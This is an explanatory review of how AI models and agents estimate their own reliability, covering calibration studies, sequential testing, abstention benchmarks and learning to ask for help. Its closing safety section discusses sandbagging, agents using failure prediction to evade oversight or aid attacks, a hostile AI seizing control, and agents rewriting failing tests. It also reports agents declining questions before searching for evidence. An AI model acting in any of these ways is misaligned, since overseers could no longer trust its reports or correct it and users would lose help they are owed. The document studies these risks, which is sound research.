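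Gaven and colleagues also tested the predictor on goals that the agent had never practised. Its estimates were wrong by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.09 for a method that knew the expert's categories. A method that tracked each goal separately was wrong by 0.53, but it is a very weak comparison because it always predicts zero for a new goal. The predictor was least accurate on growing carnivores, with an error of 0.30. Only one goal in a thousand was of this kind, so the predictor had few results to learn from.

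MAGELLAN thus provides the kind of knowledge that was missing in the contract experiment, but it takes a dedicated predictor and up to 500,000 practice attempts. MAGELLAN did this in a small world with four hidden families of achievable goals, and Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising the results to open-ended learning in the real world.

### Confidence during long tasks

An agent working on a long task gets another kind of feedback, such as error messages, failed tests and dead ends, and might use it to judge whether the current attempt is going well. Barkan and colleagues tested this with ten OpenAI and Claude models on 499 software repairs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Each model could take up to 70 actions on each repair, such as running a command, and had to state its chance of eventual success after every action.

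All ten models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models, which had learned caution from the contracts, became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they eventually solved, so at first they got better at telling successes from failures. But it also rose slowly on tasks they eventually failed, and by the later steps their AUROC was lower than at the start. Several of them recovered when asked to reflect on the finished answer. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model at the repairs, became much less overconfident as it worked. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others.

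In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 100 harder repairs and asked separate copies of each model to judge the work. One copy saw only the task and the existing code, others saw part of the attempt, and others saw the finished repair. The table shows their average estimates.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
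| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate a quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Estimate three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Estimate after seeing the finished repair | 73% | 77% | 61% |

Claude's confidence fell during the attempts by nearly the same amount whether or not the repair eventually worked. It fell slightly more on the tasks Claude solved (46 points) than on those it failed (38 points). Barkan and colleagues, by contrast, found that Sonnet models grew more confident as they worked. The results may differ because a copy of Claude judged these attempts, and a copy that reads half an attempt sees unfinished work without having planned the rest.

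Seeing the finished repair didn't help the judges either. Their AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58, while copies that had seen no attempt scored between 0.53 and 0.64. The judges that saw the repair scored lower for all three models, though the differences are not statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible repair distracts a judge from how hard the task is. For one repair that failed, a copy that hadn't seen it estimated a 45% chance of success because the right setting would be hard to find without outside documentation. A copy that had seen it found its logic sound and estimated 82%.

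Telling the judges to look for bugs reduced their overconfidence by up to 15 points. Gemini's and Claude's confidence fell further on failed repairs than on successful ones, but the difference was not significant. GPT's fell by 12 points on failures and 11 on successes, so it had again become more cautious about repairs in general. A simple formula fitted to past outcomes calibrated GPT's original estimates far better than the new instruction did, with an error of 0.01 compared with 0.30. But an error that small is little evidence of judgement, since stating 35% for every repair would also give an error near zero.

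These gaps partly reflect how hard the tasks were. A model that always gave itself a 77% chance of success would look 55 points overconfident on tasks it solves 22% of the time and 13 points underconfident on tasks it solves 90% of the time. *Blind Spots* (2026) found a mild version of this effect in newer models estimating their chances of success on computer tasks done through typed commands. On the harder of two benchmarks, their estimates fell by less than their success rates, so their overconfidence grew by two or three points. It was 13 to 15 points for GLM-5.2, a frontier model, and 38 to 41 for the small Qwen3.5-9B.

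Other tests from late 2026 had similar results. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) studied eight models acting as embodied agents, which carry out tasks through a physical or simulated body. Before starting, the models generally predicted near-complete success. Afterwards they judged the outcome more accurately, but they still tended to overestimate how much they had completed, and their confidence in these judgements had risen. During the tasks, confidence in progress reports fell for seven of the eight, but by less than the reports' accuracy did. Gemini's confidence stayed between 96% and 97% throughout. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested three families of uncertainty measures on agents that search for information over many steps. Across 15 combinations of model and benchmark, early uncertainty did not predict failure, so it could not have been used to stop failing runs early.

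### Training each step's confidence on the final outcome

Developers can train an agent to give this early warning. The rewards for honest confidence in the previous section score one answer at a time, but in a long task a sensible step may be part of an attempt that fails. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, therefore used the Brier score to compare the agent's confidence at every step with the outcome of the whole attempt. On average, the agent earns the highest reward by stating the chance that the attempt will succeed, given everything that has happened so far. This method needs no extra labels, because in this type of reinforcement learning the agent already attempts each task several times, and the successful attempts are recorded.

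Hathidara first trained Qwen2.5-7B on recorded attempts in three simulated environments: ALFWorld, a text game about household chores; TextWorld, a text adventure; and WebShop, an online shop. The table shows how well different signals separated steps in successful attempts from steps in failed ones, measured by AUROC.

| | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence before training | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
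| Confidence after training | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Step number and output length only | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Trained confidence, adjusted for both | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

The third row shows why such scores can be misleading. In ALFWorld, the agent succeeded in about 20% of attempts, but only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, so failed attempts lasted about four times as long on average. An agent could therefore get a good score just by lowering its confidence with each step. The last row shows that the agent learned more than this from training, especially in WebShop.

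Hathidara then trained the agent while it played ALFWorld, with six attempts at each task. Four versions of the reward reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 without lowering the success rate. Most of that improvement came from the agent learning that success is rare. Its Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054, but predicting a 5.7% chance of success at every step would have scored about 0.054.

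Discrimination, or how well the agent's confidence separated successful attempts from failed ones, improved less. For the first three steps, the AUROC rose from 0.69 before training to between 0.74 and 0.79 afterwards. Among the 10% of these steps where the agent was most confident, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

The overall score mixes two abilities, recognising which tasks are hard and recognising which attempts at the same task are going badly, so Hathidara measured them separately. In ALFWorld, the evidence suggests that the agent learned to recognise hard tasks. Its AUROC at the first step, before any response from the game, rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. But the agent got no better at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task, which was the criterion Hathidara had fixed in advance. In TextWorld, it did improve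 at this during the first few steps, but the effect disappeared over the whole attempt.

This is closer to knowing one's own weaknesses than anything the models learned from nine contracts. It also took far more evidence, with 2,880 training attempts in ALFWorld. The tests cover only small models and simple environments. A model with 14 billion parameters improved in the same direction, but the live test in WebShop was inconclusive because the agent rarely succeeded with or without training. The test tasks also came from the same games as the training tasks. Yax and colleagues found that a model's knowledge of its own accuracy weakened on questions unlike the training questions, and the same may happen here.

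### People with and without feedback

People are often overconfident too, but weather forecasters are an exception. They state probabilities every day and soon see whether it rained. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, reviewed operational and experimental forecasting programmes in the United States and concluded that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for both rain and temperature. Forecasters also have training, good data and a steady supply of similar cases, so this doesn't prove that feedback makes them reliable. The dot-judging experiment by Rouault and colleagues isolates the effect of feedback better, because withholding it lowered people's estimates of their own performance but not their accuracy.

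Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, compared people with chatbots. In one study, 502 people predicted the winners of a week's American football games and, before any game had been played, estimated how many of their predictions would be right. They were right 60.6% of the time and estimated 58.7%, so as a group they were well calibrated without feedback on their predictions. ChatGPT estimated 67.1% and was right 66.4% of the time, while Google's Bard estimated 65.7% and was right only 56.7% of the time.

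Individuals did much worse than the group average suggests. A typical person's estimate was off by 16 percentage points, compared with 9 for ChatGPT. But each person predicted only 12 to 16 games, so even a perfectly calibrated person would be off by about 10 points by chance. A person could learn little about their own calibration from one week's results, whereas a weather forecaster accumulates hundreds of results a year.

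People may also learn something about their own accuracy by doing a task, even if nobody marks it. In other studies by Cash and colleagues, people and chatbots answered trivia questions or identified drawings, and both tended to predict better scores than they got. Only the people seemed able to adjust their estimates afterwards, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*. Cash gives the example of people who expect to get 18 questions right, get 15, and then estimate that they got about 16. The chatbots were free versions that have since been replaced, but the agents in *EmbodiedMonitor* also remained too optimistic after seeing how their attempts had gone.

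## Turning a reliability estimate into a demand for more evidence

A learner with an accurate estimate of how often it is right still needs a rule for whether to answer now, decline, or look for more evidence first.

### The break-even rule

The tests that Kalai and colleagues proposed start from a confidence threshold and set the penalty to match. The same rule can start from the penalty. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *c* points and declining earns nothing, an answer with a probability *p* of being right earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average, which is positive only if

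*p* > *c*/(1 + *c*).

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) traces this kind of rule to a 1970 paper by Chow. With a penalty of 1 point, the assistant from the earlier examples should answer both chemistry questions (95% right) and legal questions (60% right). With a penalty of 3 points, it should answer only the chemistry questions, and with a penalty of 99 points, it should answer neither.

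Looking for more evidence can be better than declining to answer. Suppose the assistant is 85% confident and the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 points, which puts the threshold for answering at 90%. Answering would lose half a point on average. A database search that gives the right verdict 80% of the time would agree with the assistant's answer in 71% of cases, raising its confidence to 96%. If the assistant answers in those cases and declines in the rest, it earns 0.41 points on average, so the search is worthwhile if using it deducts less than 0.41 points.

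If the search is right only 60% of the time, its agreement raises confidence to 89.5%. The assistant would decline regardless of what the search found, so a single search is worthless. Two such searches together are worth 0.09 points, because confidence reaches 92.7% if both agree.

Evidence is worth gathering only if it could change the decision. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), a benchmark for agents that question people, applies this to facts missing from an agent's records. In one example, an agent plans a blend of syrups, and two of the prices in its records are out of date. Both new prices reduce the profit, but only the new maltose price changes the best blend. An agent that fails to ask about maltose therefore loses about 9% by the benchmark's measure, while one that fails to ask about glucose syrup loses nothing.

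### Wald's sequential test

A learner that can keep collecting evidence needs a rule for when to stop. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald devised one for choosing between two hypotheses. After each observation, the learner divides the probability of all the observations so far under one hypothesis by their probability under the other. It stops when this ratio passes an upper or lower limit. For an error rate of about 1% in either direction, the limits are 99 and 1/99. No other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

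Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely at first, and each check independently points to the right one with probability *r*. A check in favour of an answer multiplies its odds by *r*/(1 − *r*), and a check against it divides them by the same number. Opposite checks cancel out, so only the lead matters. When one answer is *k* checks ahead, its odds are

(*r*/(1 − *r*))^*k* to 1.

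If checks are right 80% of the time, each one multiplies the odds by 4. A lead of three gives odds of 64 to 1, or 98.5%, and a lead of four gives 256 to 1, or 99.6%. If checks are right only 60% of the time, each one multiplies the odds by 1.5, and passing 99% takes a lead of 12.

| How often a check is right | Lead needed for 99% confidence | Average number of checks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 4 |
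| 80% | 4 | 7 |
| 70% | 6 | 15 |
| 60% | 12 | 59 |
| 55% | 23 | 225 |

When the accuracy of each check falls from 80% to 60%, the required lead triples, but the number of checks grows ninefold because weak checks contradict each other more often. Stopping as soon as the evidence is clear reduces the number of checks. A learner that always made 13 checks at 80% and took the majority verdict would be right 99.3% of the time. The sequential learner is right slightly more often and needs about half as many checks.

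The rule works only if the learner's estimate of how reliable its checks are is accurate. If it estimates that they are right 80% of the time when the true figure is 60%, it will stop at a lead of four and calculate a confidence of 99.6%. Its answers will be right only 83.5% of the time. If it instead estimates 60% when the true figure is 80%, it will wait for a lead of 12 and make about 20 checks when about 7 would be enough.

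A learner's record in a subject also matters, because it sets the starting odds. The assistant's first answers in chemistry are right 95% of the time, so they start at 19 to 1. A lead of two checks at 80% takes them past 99%. Its legal answers start at 1.5 to 1 and need a lead of four, because a lead of three takes them only to 96 to 1, just short of the 99 to 1 that 99% requires.

### Checks that share a mistake

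The calculation assumes that checks go wrong independently. Suppose that on one question in ten, every check relies on the same false belief and gives the wrong verdict. On the other questions, each check is independently right 89% of the time, so overall accuracy is still 80%. A learner that stops at a lead of four will again calculate 99.6% confidence, but it will be right only 90% of the time. Requiring a larger lead won't help, because the checks never disagree on the questions where they share the false belief.

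This is a serious problem for language models that check an answer by generating it again. In self-consistency, a model works through a question many times and gives its most common answer. Adaptive versions stop early when the answers agree, so easy questions use less computation than hard ones. *ConSol* (2025) decides when to stop with a form of Wald's test. It points out that earlier methods checked the results after every sample without correcting for the repeated checks, which make a random streak more likely to look convincing at some point. In its tests, the new rule used less computation than ordinary self-consistency and was about as accurate.

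Such a rule can establish only which answer the model gives most often. *CITE* (2026), for example, guarantees only whether a particular answer is the model's most common one. If the model consistently gives the same false answer, more samples will make the learner more confident in it. *CGES* (2025) also uses the model's confidence in each sample. Its idealised theory assumes that wrong samples are spread evenly over the wrong answers, which would not hold if the samples shared a misconception, though the method still worked on real data that broke its assumptions.

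Two different kinds of check are less likely to fail together than two of the same kind. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) has a model solve a problem once by reasoning in words and once by writing a program, and can stop if the two results agree. A reliable external check would help more. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) cites theoretical work by Huang and colleagues on how many samples are needed as the model's top two answers get closer in frequency. When the gap between them halves, self-consistency needs about four times as many samples, while picking the best sample with a verifier needs only about twice as many.

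### Knowing what one knows

As the penalty *c* grows, the break-even threshold approaches 100%. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes the case of an infinite penalty as essentially the "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) framework, which Li, Littman and Walsh introduced in 2008. A KWIK learner receives a series of inputs, which an opponent may choose, and for each one it must either predict the output or say "I don't know". It sees the outcome only when it says "I don't know". A run fails if any prediction is more than *ε* from the truth, and the chance of a failed run must be at most *δ*. The learner may say "I don't know" only a limited number of times.

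Li and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an agent that repeatedly crosses a network by one of three routes. The cost of each link is a weighted sum of three known features, but the agent isn't given the weights. It first takes the middle route, at a cost of 13. Ordinary regression can then find weights that fit every cost observed so far and imply a cost of 14 for each of the other routes, so the agent stays on the middle route forever. The top route costs only 12. A KWIK learner would detect that the observed costs don't determine the cost of one link on the top route. It would provisionally assign that link a cost of zero, try the route, and find that it costs less.

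The simplest KWIK learner uses a pool of experts, one of which is always right. When all the remaining experts agree, it outputs their answer. When they disagree, it outputs "I don't know", receives the right answer and removes every expert that was wrong. Each disagreement removes at least one expert, so with 100 experts the learner outputs "I don't know" at most 99 times and never gives a wrong answer.

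An expert can be any hypothesis. Li and colleagues imagine a bar where one regular starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a particular peacemaker is there too. With ten regulars there are 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the learner can predict fights from the guest list after answering "I don't know" at most 89 times. A learner that memorised the result for each guest list might need to give that answer 1,024 times.

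Noise makes ignorance last longer. To estimate a coin's chance of heads to within *ε*, except with probability *δ*, a learner needs

ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

tosses. For a margin of 5 percentage points and a 5% chance of failure, it would say "I don't know" 738 times before its first forecast. Arbital's *Reliable prediction*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a pool for such cases in which the experts state probabilities. The learner answers when the experts who have done well so far are within *ε* of each other. Diuk, Li and Leffler, in *The Adaptive k-Meteorologists Problem*, analyse a problem of this type and prove matching upper and lower bounds on how much data it takes.

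The guarantee fails if no expert in the pool is always right. The remaining experts may then agree on a wrong answer, and the learner will give that answer without finding out that it was wrong, because it sees outcomes only when it declines to answer. A Bayesian learner has a similar problem when none of its hypotheses is true, but it keeps receiving data.

The framework is also hard to extend to larger sets of hypotheses. Suppose exactly one of about a million codes opens a lock, and the learner must predict whether each code it sees will work. An ordinary learner can always predict "no" and will make one mistake in total. A KWIK learner isn't allowed to make that mistake, so it may have to output "I don't know" for almost every code.

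Allowing a few mistakes greatly reduces how often the learner must say "I don't know". Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, study the case where the learner always sees the outcome. With a million experts and one mistake allowed, the learner sides with the majority whenever fewer than 1,000 experts dissent. If the majority is wrong, fewer than 1,000 experts remain. If 1,000 or more dissent, the learner says "I don't know", and the outcome then rules out at least 1,000 experts. The learner therefore says "I don't know" at most about 2,000 times, and a refined version reduces this limit to about 1,414. With two mistakes allowed, the limit is 300.

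But this method must track every expert, which is impractical for large pools. Sayedi and colleagues found fast versions only for a few simple kinds of rule. It is hard to prove that a learner can meet the KWIK standard with anything more complicated than a small pool of experts or a linear formula, according to Arbital, and neural networks are far more complicated than either.

### Asking for help

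Some decisions can't be undone, so a learner can't discover by trial and error which ones are dangerous. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each of 1,000 steps has a 37% chance of getting through all of them safely. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. The agent never sees how risky its actions were, and its goal is to avoid catastrophe almost as reliably as the mentor would. The paper assumes that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one.

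Plaut and colleagues prove that even this is not enough in general. In the worst case, any agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn if mistakes were harmless. The rate of asking and the gap in safety between agent and mentor then both approach zero as the number of steps grows. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes the basic method, in which the agent acts alone if its situation is close to one it has already asked about and otherwise asks for help. Distance from past cases serves as its reliability model, so the method works only if the distance measure reflects danger.

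Another line of theory studies learners that face a mixture of ordinary cases and cases planted by an adversary, a model that *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) credits to Goel and colleagues. The learner doesn't know which cases are planted. It may decline those without penalty, but it should rarely decline an ordinary one. Earlier work mostly assumed that some available rule gets every case right. Montasser drops that assumption in *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (2026). For certain classes of rules, including simple neural networks, he gives an algorithm whose rates of needless abstention and of mistakes beyond those of the best rule both approach zero.

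These theories limit how often a learner asks but don't attach a penalty to each request. *CAPTURE* (2026) derives a break-even rule for when each request has one. The agent should ask when its own chance of error exceeds the answerer's chance of error plus the penalty for asking, measured as a fraction of the penalty for a mistake. Suppose a lawyer is wrong 5% of the time and the penalty for a consultation is a tenth of the penalty for a mistake. The assistant should then ask whenever its own chance of error is above 15%, so it should ask about legal questions, which it gets wrong 40% of the time, but not chemistry questions, which it gets wrong 5% of the time. The rule assumes that the answerer is equally likely to be wrong whichever answer is true.

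An agent can also search for the answer before asking a person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyses a model in which the best policy is to search a certain number of times and then ask. As the penalty for using human attention increases, that number grows without limit, provided each further search has some chance of success.

An agent's estimate of what advice is worth may be wrong. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes subtracting a safety margin from the estimate and asking only if the remainder exceeds the price of the request. If the margin covers the estimation error, every request the agent makes is worth its price, and any worthwhile request it skips would have brought a net gain of less than twice the margin. The agent may also not know how reliable its adviser is. In *Learning to Trust*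 (2025), simulated agents inferred how good their adviser was from its suggestions and mostly stopped consulting poor ones.

### Whether language models decline when they should

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One example asks how much medicine to give a dog, and states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Any reply that avoided a definite answer, including a request for the missing fact, counted as abstention. Most models did well on questions that nobody can answer but poorly on those with missing details or false assumptions. Larger Llama models did no better than small ones.

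Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from and found that training to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even when the researchers deleted the necessary facts from mathematics problems and left only the final question. When one of the models was allowed to reason for longer, it solved more of the answerable problems but did no better at declining the others, and on one set it did worse. It often expressed doubt in its reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models can internally recognise that a problem is unsolvable without declining it.

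Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the cause is rewards for correct answers, which favour definite replies. In one series of models whose training stages are public, abstention mostly improved until the stage that introduced these rewards, then got worse. A prompt describing when to abstain improved abstention in both kinds of model. The comparison covers only two pairs of models, now more than a year old. It also tests whether a model recognises a defective question, not whether it recognises that it doesn't know the answer to a good one.

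### Ignoring the stated penalty

Moon tested the break-even rule on 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a factual question and an instruction to answer only if the model's chance of being right was above a given threshold. The abstention rate depended on the wording of the prompt rather than on the threshold. At a threshold of 75%, adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average rate from 20% to 91%. But with that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, although a higher threshold should raise it.

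These models failed even when Moon's prompt gave them a possible answer and its chance of being right, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold for answering and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.04. Better reliability estimates would not have helped them, because they barely used the probabilities they were given.

Larger models respond more to the threshold, but not enough. Moon cites a test by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more often as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, however, all four would have scored higher by never answering. In another study that Moon cites, GPT-4o declined to answer 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. Wu and colleagues found that frontier models chose better when the prompt separated the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating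 the expected score. This fits the contract experiment, where models stated a probability first and then chose fairly sensibly.

Developers can instead apply the threshold outside the model. They ask the model how likely its answer is to be right, correct that figure using graded examples, and withhold the answer if the figure is below the threshold. Raising the threshold then never increases the number of answers. At a threshold of 50%, this method clearly outscored the instruction to reply "I abstain". But when Moon fitted the correction on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the method did worse than that instruction at a threshold of 75%. Rabanser and Papernot treat a change in the data as a separate source of error, which better confidence scores on the original data don't remove.

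### Current scores

The testing company Artificial Analysis asks models difficult factual questions and subtracts 1 point for each wrong answer, so the break-even threshold is 50%. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above 0, so they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current version of the test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% right and a score of 67. This version removed questions that had become too easy, so easier questions don't explain the rise.

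Those figures imply that Fable 5.2 gave a wrong answer to about 12% of questions and no full answer to about 9%. So it gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it didn't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate. Two Gemini 4 models had a rate of 4%. But a low rate proves little by itself, since a model can achieve it by declining nearly every question. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belonged to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

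The best model depends on the penalty. The table compares Fable 5.2 with an imaginary cautious model that gets 60% right and has a hallucination rate of 4%.

| | Right | Wrong | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 67 | −29 |
| Imaginary cautious model | 60% | 1.6% | 58 | 46 |

With a penalty of 9, Fable 5.2 would do worse than a model that never answered, unless it answered more selectively, and these scores don't show whether it would.

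Benchmarks have begun to reward caution, as Kalai and colleagues wanted. In Artificial Analysis's (2026) main index, factual accuracy counts for 10% and avoiding hallucination for 5%. Its separate index for models that make decisions (Artificial Analysis, 2026) now gives credit for calibrated confidence. One test in that index uses ten wordings of the "I don't know" option, which is sensible because wording strongly affected Moon's models.

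### Declining without looking

A model can abstain often without declining the right questions. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight recent models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, while ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63% of questions. When the researchers replaced the right answer with another wrong one, abstention rose by an average of 5 percentage points, and the rise was statistically significant for two models, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The small rise is partly reasonable, because a model that already abstained for lack of knowledge had no reason to change its reply. But a model that almost always picked an option, even after the change, was then choosing among only wrong answers.

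A model's doubt can also lower its confidence without making it abstain. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) removed necessary information from clinical questions. GPT-5 abstained in 19% of cases, compared with 38% for the older GPT-4o. Yet its average confidence was lower (69% compared with 86%), and it made fewer than half as many unsupported choices with high confidence. GPT-5 would therefore be safer for a doctor who saw the confidence figures, but not for a program that acted on the answers alone.

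Agents with tools can look for the missing evidence, but some of the newest ones decline to answer before looking. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested agents on questions about changes to land over four decades of satellite images. In 36 runs, the right answer was "insufficient evidence". Ten models gave that answer at least 30 times, and GPT-6 Astra gave it every time, but Gemini 3 Flash gave it only 5 times.

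But Astra also declined 39% of a set of questions that required it to recognise something in an image. It typically stopped after two tool calls, usually without opening an image. GPT-6.1 Sol declined 30% of the same questions after about three calls. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 declined fewer than 5%, and only after about 12 calls. The abstention rates don't show whether further searching would have led Astra to the right answers. However, when the models that gave up early did answer such questions, they typically made five to ten calls first, so they were giving up well before they usually had enough evidence to answer.

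## What reliable self-assessment would change for AI safety

When an AI system answers a factual question, someone can usually look up the answer. People can check much less of its work when it conducts research, builds software or advises a government. Many safety researchers therefore want AI systems to recognise when they are likely to be wrong. But a hostile system could use the same ability, and it is unclear how any system could learn it for questions that never get a definite answer.

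### Catching errors before people rely on them

A system that recognised its weak answers could recheck them or warn its users. This matters particularly for safety research, because developers plan to hand much of it to AI. A system's argument that its successor is safe might read well but contain a subtle mistake. If nobody finds it, the developers could release a dangerous system without anyone intending harm.

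Self-monitoring might also make a system behave more consistently. An agent that is about to rewrite a failing test so that its code passes might detect that this conflicts with most of its instructions. An agent with a long-term memory might check a new goal before storing it as a priority. But these checks don't supply good goals, so they would make a badly behaved system more consistent as well as a mostly well-behaved one. They would also make systems more capable in general, which could bring more dangerous systems sooner.

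Noticing a problem is also not enough. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a model can express doubt in its reasoning and still give a definite answer.

In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026) argue for a broader set of skills. They define wisdom as the ability to handle problems that calculation can't solve, for example because the values at stake have no common scale or because nobody can list the possible outcomes. People have many rules of thumb for such problems, but the rules often conflict, and a wise person is good at choosing between them. In one example, a leading cardiologist consults a junior colleague because the colleague knows more about the patient's history.

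Johnson and colleagues prefer to give AI systems good ways of reasoning rather than a fixed set of values, because people disagree about values and today's values may be mistaken. They suggest a bias towards inaction, in which a system holds back if an action would be harmful by any of several conflicting human standards. To apply this rule, the system has to know how well it understands those standards. The rule's obvious weakness is that doing nothing can also cause harm.

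"Imagining and Building Wise Machines" leaves open whether someone could turn wise AI to malicious ends, and accepts that the AI's wisdom might differ from ours in ways that hurt us. Its main reply is that without wise AI, development would continue on its present course, with capabilities advancing quickly without metacognitive skills, rather than halt. That is persuasive if development will continue at the same speed either way, and less so if the skills themselves speed it up. The paper also notes that people who reason wisely tend to care more about the common good, but this is weak evidence about machines.

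### Overconfidence as a danger in itself

Suppose a company asks an AI to make its successor safe, and the AI sincerely reports 99% confidence in a method that has a 70% chance of working. The AI has no bad intentions to discover, and its internal activity may show no sign of doubt. A calibrated AI would say it needed more time, and might help persuade people to slow down. The developers could still ignore that advice, or train the AI to stop giving it.

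Critics of this worry reply that an AI able to build a more powerful one must be good at learning from its mistakes. General overconfidence is among the easiest mistakes to correct, because the system only has to compare its stated confidence with its results and adjust. The evidence on current models is mixed. Kaddour and colleagues corrected one model's estimates almost completely with a simple formula fitted to past outcomes, but GPT-4.1 barely changed its own estimates after repeated failures. The correction also requires results, so an AI could be well calibrated about whether its code passes tests and still be overconfident about how its successor will behave in untested situations.

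Overconfidence also has an apparent advantage, because a hostile AI that overestimates its chance of seizing control may try too soon, fail, and alert everyone to the danger. Better calibration could remove that warning. But a failed attempt might still kill people, and the possible warning doesn't justify leaving well-meaning systems overconfident. Developers can also test for hostile goals through experiments, without waiting for an attack.

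Barkan and colleagues describe more specific risks. An agent that can predict its own failures is more useful to a cyberattacker, because a failed action can lead to detection. The same ability would help an agent evade its developers' oversight. A model might also score badly on a test on purpose to hide what it can do, which researchers call *sandbagging*. To reach a target score, it has to know which questions it can answer. Suppose it wants to score 45% and believes it can solve 90% of the questions, but can solve only 60%. It will try half the questions, fail the rest deliberately and score only 30%. Barkan and colleagues think current models would undershoot by enough for evaluators to notice, but warn that calibration could improve rapidly.

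Developers can't easily make a system better at predicting its failures on useful tasks without also making it better at predicting them on harmful ones. An agent that can predict which repairs it will get wrong has much of what it needs to predict which break-ins would fail. Whether the ability does more good than harm therefore depends on the system's goals and on who can use it.

### Questions that nobody marks

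Every method of learning reliability in the earlier sections needs outcomes, and some of the most important questions never produce one.

The effects of a plan may take decades to appear, long after the system has to choose the next one. People also never see what would have happened under the plans they rejected. They may disagree about what would count as a right answer to a question about what people value. Johnson and colleagues add that some choices change the preferences of the person who makes them, so the person's later judgment doesn't settle whether the choice was right when they made it.

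Developers can replace the missing outcomes with human approval, but the system then learns how often people approve its work. Suppose 70 of every 100 plans that an assistant proposes will turn out well, but reviewers approve 90. If the assistant states 90% confidence in each plan, its average Brier score against the reviewers' marks is 0.09. If it states 70%, the true success rate, it gets a worse score, 0.13. A proper scoring rule rewards accurate predictions of whatever the marks record, which here is approval, so it would train the assistant to be overconfident that its plans will turn out well.

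A system could instead carry over an estimate from subjects with marks, as the beta-binomial learner does automatically. If it has learned the distribution Beta(8, 2) from marked subjects, it will estimate an 80% chance of being right in an unmarked one. The estimate will still be 80% after a thousand answers in that subject, because none of them were marked.

This assumes that the unmarked subject is like a random draw from the marked ones, which is doubtful because developers use marks to improve a system as well as to measure it. The system has probably had less correction in subjects where nobody can mark its answers. Its accuracy there is likely to be lower, and we can't tell how much lower from the marked subjects.

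Developers can test part of the assumption by hiding the marks in several checkable subjects, asking the system to estimate its accuracy in each, and then revealing the results. The evidence so far is not encouraging, since Yax and colleagues found that trained confidence followed output consistency more closely on questions unlike the training questions. On a question about values, consistent answers show only that the system has a settled opinion. Even a good result would show only transfer from one checkable subject to another, which may be easier than transfer to subjects that can't be checked.

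Forecasting could give a system more questions on which its answers can be marked. It could practise predicting clinical trial results, official statistics and company results, which all become known within months or years. It could also divide a long plan into steps that people can check. If a plan has ten independent steps and each is 95% likely to work, there is about a 60% chance that all of them will work. But that figure doesn't account for effects that nobody thought to list, and it doesn't measure whether the result would be good for people.

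### Why an uncertain system might let people stop it

A system that can't check its understanding of what people want could at least let them overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a system would have a reason to do so. A robot wants to do whatever is best for a person but is unsure how much the person would value a certain action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. Switching the robot off is worth zero to the person.

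If the person always chooses correctly, waiting for their decision is never worse for the robot than acting, and it is better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Unlike a random power cut, the person's decision gives the robot information about the action's value.

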